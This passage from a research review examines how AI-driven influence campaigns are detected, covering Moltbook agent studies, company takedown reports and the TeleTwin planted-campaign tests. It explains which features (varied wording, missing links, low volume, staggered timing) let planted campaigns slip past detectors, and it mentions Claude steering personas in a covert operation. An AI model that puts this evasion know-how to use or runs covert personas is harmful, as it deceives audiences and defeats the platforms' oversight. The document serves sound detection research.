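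The operators also did not fully meet the definition of a swarm, because they varied their content little. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents' posts. A more careful operator might vary its posts more. The simulation is also very small, operators make up a fifth of its population, and its audience consists of language models, which may not be as willing to repost as people are, or may be more willing.

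### What AI agents do on Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026, is a forum laid out like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. People register the agents and write their instructions. Most of these agents are not part of any campaign, so Moltbook can show how AI accounts behave towards one another on an open platform, but not how people respond to them.

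In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) found 10,323 cascades in the first three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. They defined a cascade as a set of posts by at least two agents that share a sequence of two to five words, rather than tracing reposts, and treated the earliest post as the origin. Cascade sizes above about 100 posts followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades of at least 2,000 posts were about a third as common as cascades of at least 1,000.

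Sharing two words is weak evidence that anything spread. Two agents may use the same phrase because they run on the same language model or follow the same template. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes substantial templating and duplication on the platform. Exactly 10,000 of the cascades were textual, which suggests the extraction stopped at a preset limit.

Yee and Koh also estimated how repeated exposure to a phrase affects an agent's chance of adopting it. For $k$ exposures, their logistic regression gives

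$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -4.88 + 0.328\,k - 0.0074\,k^2$$

The negative last term means that each exposure raises the odds by less than the one before. The first exposure multiplies the odds by about 1.38 and the eleventh by about 1.19. If $k$ is a plain count, the probability of adoption is 0.8% with no exposure, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty, and it declines from the twenty-third exposure on. Yee and Koh call this saturation. The fitted probability curve, however, gets steeper over the first dozen exposures before it flattens.

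In the independent-cascade model, every exposure has the same chance of success, so the curve flattens slightly from the start and never falls. The fitted curve differs from this curve at both ends.

Yee and Koh's second estimate seems to conflict with the rising curve, and they do not reconcile the two. A Cox model, which estimates how quickly agents adopt a phrase, gave a hazard ratio of 0.528 per exposure, so each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. One possible explanation is that the regression relates the number of exposures to whether an agent adopts at all, while the Cox model covers only agents that have not yet adopted, and those may be the least interested.

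Suppose half of 100 agents adopt a phrase with probability 0.6 each time they see it, and the other half never do. At the first exposure, 30 adopt it. At the second, 12 of the remaining 70 do, and at the third, about 5 of the remaining 58. The rate falls from 30% to 17% to 8%, even though every agent follows the independent-cascade rule. So the hazard ratio does not establish that repetition puts agents off. Lerman found a similar effect from mixing different kinds of users on Digg and Twitter.

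### Broadcasting, and who is behind the agents

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) drew a link from each commenter to the post's author during Moltbook's first 12 days and found that only about 1% of links ran in both directions. The paper describes this pattern as mostly broadcast. However, its data included only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post. It left out replies to comments, including a post author's answers to commenters, so the 1% understates how much the agents conversed.

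Nigel Williams and Nicole Ferdinand compared Moltbook with platforms for people. According to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), their study found that active agents formed a nearly fully connected network within a day but returned contact far less often than users of Reddit and Bluesky. Williams and Ferdinand concluded that the agents mainly broadcast.

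The longest study covers eight months, about 4.2 million posts and 185,000 active agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) also had data on nested replies, and found that larger discussions were wider but hardly deeper. Discussions with anywhere from 25 to 99 comments were typically three steps deep.

De Marzo and colleagues compared these trees with a branching process at the epidemic threshold, in which each comment draws one further comment on average. In that process, depth and width both grow as the square root of the number of comments $n$, but on Moltbook depth grew as $n^{0.1}$ and width as $n^{1.1}$. This version of the epidemic model therefore does not fit the Moltbook trees. People's discussions on Reddit and Twitter show a similar trade-off between depth and width, so a wide, shallow tree does not show that the accounts are AI.

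De Marzo and colleagues warn that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could persist there indefinitely. That result comes from models in which a contagion spreads along the links of a network with huge hubs. But the researchers say Moltbook's agents find posts by browsing communities and ranked feeds, not through social links, so the result may not apply there.

It is also unclear how much of these patterns comes from AI agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people steered the agents. The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest an agent acting on its own and irregular gaps suggest a person prompting it. Among the 9,838 agents with enough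 posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

Li's measure divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, and a score above 1 counts as human influence. The platform was down for 44 hours during the two weeks of data. If the calculation includes the outage, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced. The 54.8% share of agents classed as human-influenced may therefore be too high.

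A few operators also produced much of the activity. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. De Marzo and colleagues had to discard the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the collected comments. The crudest coordination on Moltbook was easy to see because it piled thousands of comments onto a few posts.

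### Networks that companies shut down

Covert networks aimed at people look less advanced than the forecast swarms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned operators as repeatedly adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. In the networks OpenAI has described since, people typically asked the model for text, often in batches, and the text then appeared on social media accounts. These networks do not meet the fourth part of the definition, minimal human oversight. The operation Anthropic described, in which Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment or ignore, comes closer.

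OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT for seven short posts in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-seen post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the size of an account's audience probably mattered more to how many people saw a post than the use of AI.

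That report and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) allow a rough comparison of posting patterns:

| Network | What its accounts posted | Contact between its accounts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts fed by the Rybar-linked user | Different short texts on X and Telegram | Some Telegram posts quoted one another | 57 to over 150,000 views for one batch on X |
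| Defenders of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles on fake news Pages, and comments | Most comments appeared under the network's own articles | Usually under ten reactions per Facebook post, though news sites ran some articles |
| China-linked campaign on data centres | Short comments and images on X | Operators planned cross-account interaction on Facebook | Little or no engagement |
| China-linked campaign on tariffs | Short comments and cartoons on X | Linked accounts reposted some of its content | Little or no engagement |

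Most of the activity found in these networks is original text, partly because of how OpenAI finds them. It sees users' requests for text and then searches the internet for matches. A repost needs no new text, so OpenAI would miss most reposting unless it noticed it on the platform. It did notice some in the tariff campaign, where accounts that had not posted any text from its models reposted and promoted the campaign's accounts. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

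The reports do not give the share of original posts, replies and reposts for any whole network, and they cover only networks that a company caught. Networks may commonly use AI to write comments. The Israeli network that Meta removed in the first half of 2026 mass-produced comments to raise engagement with its own main accounts, and the Argentine campaign posted most of its comments under its own articles.

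Operators also use posts to send people elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted a self-described institute of experts. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that the operation had no "viral bot army" and used social media to push people towards something that looked credible. Its success would be measured by visits to a website rather than by the size of a repost tree.

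### Many tiny cascades

When each persona writes its own post, the campaign no longer forms a single cascade that someone could examine. In the earlier example, by contrast, an obscure author's post drew fifty reposts from controlled accounts and fifty from their ordinary followers, all in one cascade with a suspiciously high repost rate among the author's followers.

Suppose instead that the fifty accounts are AI personas. Each still has 100 ordinary followers, but writes its own version of the message. With a repost probability of 0.005, a post produces a cascade of two accounts on average, and 61% of the posts get no reposts. The campaign still gains about fifty reposts from ordinary accounts, but its fifty cascades look like those of ordinary posts.

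An independent-cascade model fits all fifty cascades because the followers behave as the model assumes. Each cascade is equally probable under coordination and organic spreading, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of all fifty ratios is also 1. The accounts share a subject and a plan, but the model includes neither.

Goel and colleagues found that posts on Twitter normally produce tiny cascades. On Moltbook, 69% of the posts that Jose and colleagues collected had no comments. A post that nobody passes on therefore gives little reason to suspect the account behind it.

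Pooling the posts can help if the followers do not respond normally. If the personas bought fake followers who never repost anything, all fifty posts would get no reposts. At a repost probability of 0.005, the chance that none of 5,000 followers reposts the message is about one in 77 billion. But this test requires knowing which fifty accounts to pool. Repost rates also vary between people, and plenty of real users with 100 followers never get a repost.

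Detectors that compare accounts can have the same problem. The similarity method used on the UK election data links accounts that repost the same tweets, so it cannot link personas that never repost. AMDN-HAGE learns from activity lists, one for each original post, so fifty personas that write separately and ignore one another would appear in fifty different lists.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for up to 100,000 agents because they were concerned that a campaign can look dispersed account by account and still be coordinated as a whole. They do not present this as a finding. Their experiments compare how simulated people's beliefs change with and without operators. The researchers do not claim that the sizes of these changes carry over to real audiences.

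Personas that post separately have limited reach. Fifty personas with 100 followers each can put a message into at most 5,000 feeds before anyone reposts it. To reach more people, they need large accounts, a recommender that picks up their posts, or help from one another. Helping one another leaves traces, such as comments under the same article or reposts of the same message. Several of the networks in OpenAI's reports left such traces, and so did the operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, who had no instructions to cooperate.

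The takedown reports do not include a network that relied only on separate posts. Such networks may be rare because they achieve little, or investigators may be failing to find them. Takedown data cannot show which explanation is correct, so some researchers add AI campaigns to real data, knowing every account involved in the campaigns.

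## Whether detectors find AI campaigns planted in real data

Researchers plant a campaign by writing its posts themselves and adding them to a record of real activity. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) did this in *TeleTwin* with data from Telegram, a messaging service where the owner of a public channel posts to all its subscribers. Other channels can forward a post, and the forwarded post shows the channel it came from.

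The researchers collected all of the roughly 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the fighting in Gaza or between Israel and Iran. The researchers then invented channels, usually ten per campaign, and gave each the style of a real channel. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, based on that day's news. It also wrote campaign posts, usually four a day, that pushed a fictional claim, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

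They tested 20 versions of the campaign, generating each one three times, and published none of them on Telegram. The channels copied one text, reworded it or wrote in a mixture of Russian and English. They posted together or hours apart, with or without a shared link, in a calm fortnight in July or during the war between Israel and Iran in June.

### What each detector caught

The researchers tried five kinds of detector, each of which counts a different sort of match between the posts of two channels. If channels $i$ and $j$ published $n_i$ and $n_j$ original posts and had $c_{ij}$ matches, the tie between them is

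$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without division by the number of posts, large ordinary channels ranked above the planted ones, because large news channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | What counts as a match | Campaigns it was built for | Other campaigns |
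|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same wording | 1.00 | About 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Shared links | The same link | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Synchrony | Posts at the same moments, more often than activity predicts | About 0.95 | About 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Similar words | Many of the same words and phrases | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.63 to 0.98 for reworded posts |
| Similar meaning | Posts that say much the same thing, even in different languages | 1.00 at four posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one post a day |

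The detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronized posting each worked only on the pattern they were built for. The meaning-based detector uses a model that represents posts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, in both English and Russian. It found every campaign that posted four times a day per channel, including bilingual campaigns and those during the war.

The meaning-based detector largely failed when each channel published only one campaign post a day, despite an AUC of 0.87. When each channel restated the claim in its own voice, the ten highest-scoring channels included on average 0.3 of the ten planted ones. The data had 195 ordinary channels, so an AUC of 0.87 means that about 25 of them outrank a typical campaign channel.

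This follows from the formula. Suppose every campaign post matches one post from each of the five other planted channels, and ordinary posts match nothing. If a channel makes four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, each tie is $4/14$ and the five ties total about 1.4. With only one campaign post a day, each tie is $1/11$ and the total is about 0.45. In one week of July, with no campaign present, a tenth of the real channels the researchers scored had totals of 0.44 or more, because many channels relay the same news agencies.

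A threshold low enough to catch 80% of these low-volume channels also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32 false alarms for eight correct flags. Planted channels made up about 5% of the total in this test, probably a far larger share than on a real platform. For campaigns with four posts a day, the same threshold flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels.

The mistakes also varied by political side. The meaning-based detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative geopolitical commentary, 29% of open-source intelligence channels, 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli channels. But the bias depends on the detector. During the war, the one based on similar words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

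"Ordinary" only means that the researchers did not plant the channel. The real channels include Russian and Iranian state outlets, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute many of the false alarms to aggregators and state-aligned outlets that echo one another. Some of these outlets may coordinate, so some flags counted as false alarms could be correct.

### The simulated platform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram. One language model ran 100 channels, each with a real channel's description, sample posts and posting habits. Every simulated hour, the model read recent messages on behalf of each active channel and decided what to write or forward. The news came from real posts by 20 state-affiliated channels.

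The simulation followed events fairly well. The model was not given the information that a war had begun in June, but its daily number of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number. A simple statistical model that scaled each channel's activity to the amount of official news reached 0.64. On the first day of the war, however, the simulation produced only about twice the usual volume of posts, while the real volume was more than ten times the usual level.

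Every detector failed to find the planted channels in the simulated data. The meaning-based detector had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, and catching 80% of the planted channels would have meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others. The main reason was that the simulated channels were already very similar to one another. With no campaign present, a typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, compared with 0.14 for its real counterpart. The simulated channels read the same news and shared one model, so they kept writing nearly the same post. The planted channels also published more ordinary posts than in the real data, which would have lowered their scores against any background.

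Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that ordinary posts on real platforms could also become more alike if AI writes a growing share of them. Having one model write for 100 channels probably exaggerates this effect, because real users have different interests and use different models and instructions.

In some runs of the simulation, the researchers added each planted channel to the reading lists of five ordinary ones, which made it possible to watch a campaign spread. Ordinary channels forwarded campaign posts zero to five times in a week, but they published 24 to 50 posts of their own that restated the campaign's claims within a day. In each run, 10 to 15 channels did this. Restating a claim leaves no repost link, so a repost tree would show almost none of this spread.

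When ordinary channels could not read the planted channels, none of them restated the campaign's claims. This is good evidence that the campaign caused the restatements, but the researchers ran this check only for the campaign with reworded posts about invented organisations. The other campaign used vague rumours, which channels reading the same war news might repeat by coincidence. A language model that has just read a claim may also be more willing to repeat it than a person who runs a channel.

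Restatement also makes the detector's output harder to interpret. In each run, 6 to 11 of the ordinary channels that the meaning-based detector flagged resembled the campaign's members because they had picked up its claims.

### Whether the models' misfit explains the misses

SIR and independent-cascade models fit broadcasting badly when it reaches people outside the follower links. In these tests, that poor fit does not explain why detectors missed some of the planted campaigns.

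None of the five detectors models spreading. They compare texts, links and posting times, so how well an SIR model fits a channel's forwards would not affect its score. In the real-data test, the campaigns did not spread because the researchers had added them to a stored file, where no real channel could react to them. Some campaigns did spread in the simulation, but the meaning-based detector did about equally badly whether or not ordinary channels could read the planted channels.

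The researchers could identify other causes because they changed one feature of a campaign at a time:

- **Varied wording.** Detection of identical text fell from perfect to chance when each channel wrote its own version. The meaning-based detector still found these campaigns, so the information was there but the first detector did not use it.
- **Missing links.** The detector of shared links had nothing to count when posts carried none.
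- **Low volume.** For one reworded campaign, the share of planted channels among the ten most suspicious fell from 100% to 10% when the campaign posts dropped from four a day to one and nothing else changed.

Spreading the posts over several hours likewise defeated only the synchrony detector. The low-volume campaigns were hard for the meaning-based detector to find because the ordinary channels already resembled one another.

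Telegram is also a broadcast platform, where each post goes from one channel to many subscribers, whether or not the channel is planted. A model that requires person-to-person spreading would fit planted and ordinary channels badly, so a poor fit would not help tell them apart. Forwards between channels form cascades, but only 10% of the messages were forwards, and fewer than half of those came from another channel in the data. A model of spreading along these links could therefore account for at most about one message in twenty.

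Even those ordinary forwards are not independent of one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated channels that each chose their forwards without regard to the others. About 0.1% of the simulated cascades reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% of the real ones. Large cascades were also 61% more common in the summer of the war than in the spring. Anyone who had treated these departures from independence as a sign of coordination would have mistaken the effect of news for coordination.

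A spreading model cannot make up for what the detectors miss, partly because a restated post has no recorded parent. The model must treat it as the start of a new cascade. Spread along links also accounts for little of what people now see on some platforms. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures that put friends' content at 7% of the time people spend on Instagram and 17% on Facebook.

A poor fit can even help to catch accounts, if the model describes something other than spreading. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, trained a neural version of a Hawkes process on the posting times of all accounts, including the operators'. Operators are rare, so the model mostly learns the habits of ordinary users. An account's score is

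$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{M}\log p(t)\right) \times \exp\!\left(\frac{T}{\beta}\right)$$

where $M$ is its number of posts and $p(t)$ is the probability that the model assigns to their timing. The less probable the timing, the higher the first factor. In the second factor, $T$ is a language model's judgement of whether the account belongs to an operation, based on what it posted and when, and $\beta$ sets how much that judgement counts. It corrects for the operators' own timelines having slipped into the training data.

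The method beat its competitors on five real, labelled operations. But the timing model looks at each account's posts separately and includes no links between accounts, so it detects unusual posting rhythms rather than a failure to spread from person to person. Genuine users, such as night-shift nurses, could also have unusual rhythms.

Detectors also miss campaigns that differ from the ones they were trained on. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors that used text, patterns of spreading or both on 20 campaigns that Twitter had taken down. The average F1 scores were 0.84 to 0.92 when the detectors were trained and tested on the same state's accounts, but 0.52 to 0.55 when they were tested on another state's.

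The classifier that scored 98.7% was never put through this harder test. The text-only detector also lost accuracy, so problems with the spreading data cannot be the only cause of the drop. Most of what the detectors had learned was specific to one operator, and no operator in those archives was reacting to the detectors.

### Other tests with known accounts

A test with real people points to the same weakness. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a small social network built for research, with 225 human participants and 80 automated accounts that adapted their behaviour as they went. Detectors not trained on this network were right 39% to 56% of the time, and one of them flagged everybody.

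The participants did better when pooled as a crowd, and 67% of the accounts the crowd flagged were bots. Of the accounts that one participant reported, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those that four participants reported. But participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those were bots. The 67% is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave more weight to participants who had judged these same accounts well.

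Training on the network's own accounts raised the detectors' scores well above the crowd's, and combining human reports with AI predictions did best. Human and detector judgments of individual accounts matched little more often than chance, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Platforms already collect user reports, so this is one of the more practical results, though 86 active participants are a small sample.

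Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, looked for the effect of a campaign before looking for its members. They planted invented accounts in historical Amazon reviews and compared the star ratings an item received in each period with its usual ratings. If an item normally gets half four-star and half five-star reviews, a period with only five-star reviews is half a star away from normal. The method subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce, which leaves a distortion $d_t$ for period $t$. Each account then collects the total

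$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of reviews account $u$ wrote in that period. An account scores high if it keeps turning up where ratings are distorted, and merely being active does not help, since distortions below the chance level count as negative.

The researchers matched each planted account with an equally active account in an untouched copy of the same reviews. Review counts could not separate the two groups, while the distortion score did so with an AUC of 0.744. However, that score was measured against the untouched copy, which a real platform would not have. Ratings are also easier to summarise than posts. For AI personas that write separate posts, an investigator would first have to decide what to measure, perhaps the share of comments that take one side, and the researchers did not test this.

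*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that outperformed 11 others on two labelled collections of bots driven by language models. One of these, BotSim-24, has more bots than humans, so the researchers removed bots from the training data to make the numbers equal. They kept the original mixture for the final test, which they call realistic, although ordinary users greatly outnumber bots on a real platform.

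*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a much larger source of posts with a known origin. In a four-week competition, 108 student teams built bots to influence a fictional election, and the bots wrote about 7.07 million posts. The study did not test detectors. Of 69 students who answered, 40% thought they could tell rival teams' bots from the platform's own AI characters, but the researchers did not check whether they could.

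### How closely planted campaigns resemble real ones

A planted campaign may be easier or harder to find than a real one, and if the ordinary accounts are also simulated, they may be unrealistically easy to tell apart from it. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), one test mixed 6 coordinated users with 40 ordinary ones whose posting times were uniformly random over a week. Real people sleep and react to the same football match, so they would post at the same time by chance more often than these simulated users did.

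*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that randomly chosen comparison accounts often inflate the scores of bot detectors. It recommends comparing bots with ordinary users who post equally often, and training detectors on older elections and testing them on newer ones. *CoSimRec* (2026), which plants coordinated content in a simulated recommender, cautions that civic campaigns and emergencies also produce synchronised posting. The simulation's 200 users could not represent much of that variety.

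*TeleTwin* avoids part of this problem by using real channels as the background, but its campaigns are still simplified. The planted channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. No person edited the posts or adjusted the plan. The channels' ordinary posts were based mostly on headlines from Russian state outlets, so they may be less varied than a real channel's.

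The planted posts may also be easier to recognise as AI-written than the five detectors' results suggest. In a separate test, a simple classifier based on short sequences of letters distinguished the simulated channels' posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not try this on the planted campaigns. It might work well on unedited text from one model and badly on text that people had revised. It would also detect AI writing, not coordination, and many honest channel owners use AI to write.

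Because the campaign in *TeleTwin* is planted, its members are known, which is usually not the case in studies of real channels alone. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), scored Telegram channels for signs of coordination without planting a campaign. Rybar, the Russian network mentioned in OpenAI's report, scored high on similarity of meaning but came last overall. It posts in Russian, so it shared few phrases with the English-language channels. Without labels, the study could not determine whether the low ranking was a mistake.

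It is also uncertain how far real campaigns have moved towards the varied wording of the planted ones. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared tweets by Russian trolls on the evening of a 2016 presidential debate with posts from the evening of a 2024 debate. Retweets fell from 40% of posts to 0.01%, and the average overlap in wording between posts on the same subject fell from 0.99 to 0.27, where 1 means identical.

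They read this as a shift from repeating messages to generating them. But the 2016 tweets came from a known operation, while the 2024 collection is general talk about the election, most of it presumably by people with no part in any campaign. Ordinary people word things differently. The near absence of retweets may also reflect how the 2024 data was collected, since retweeting remained common on the platform.
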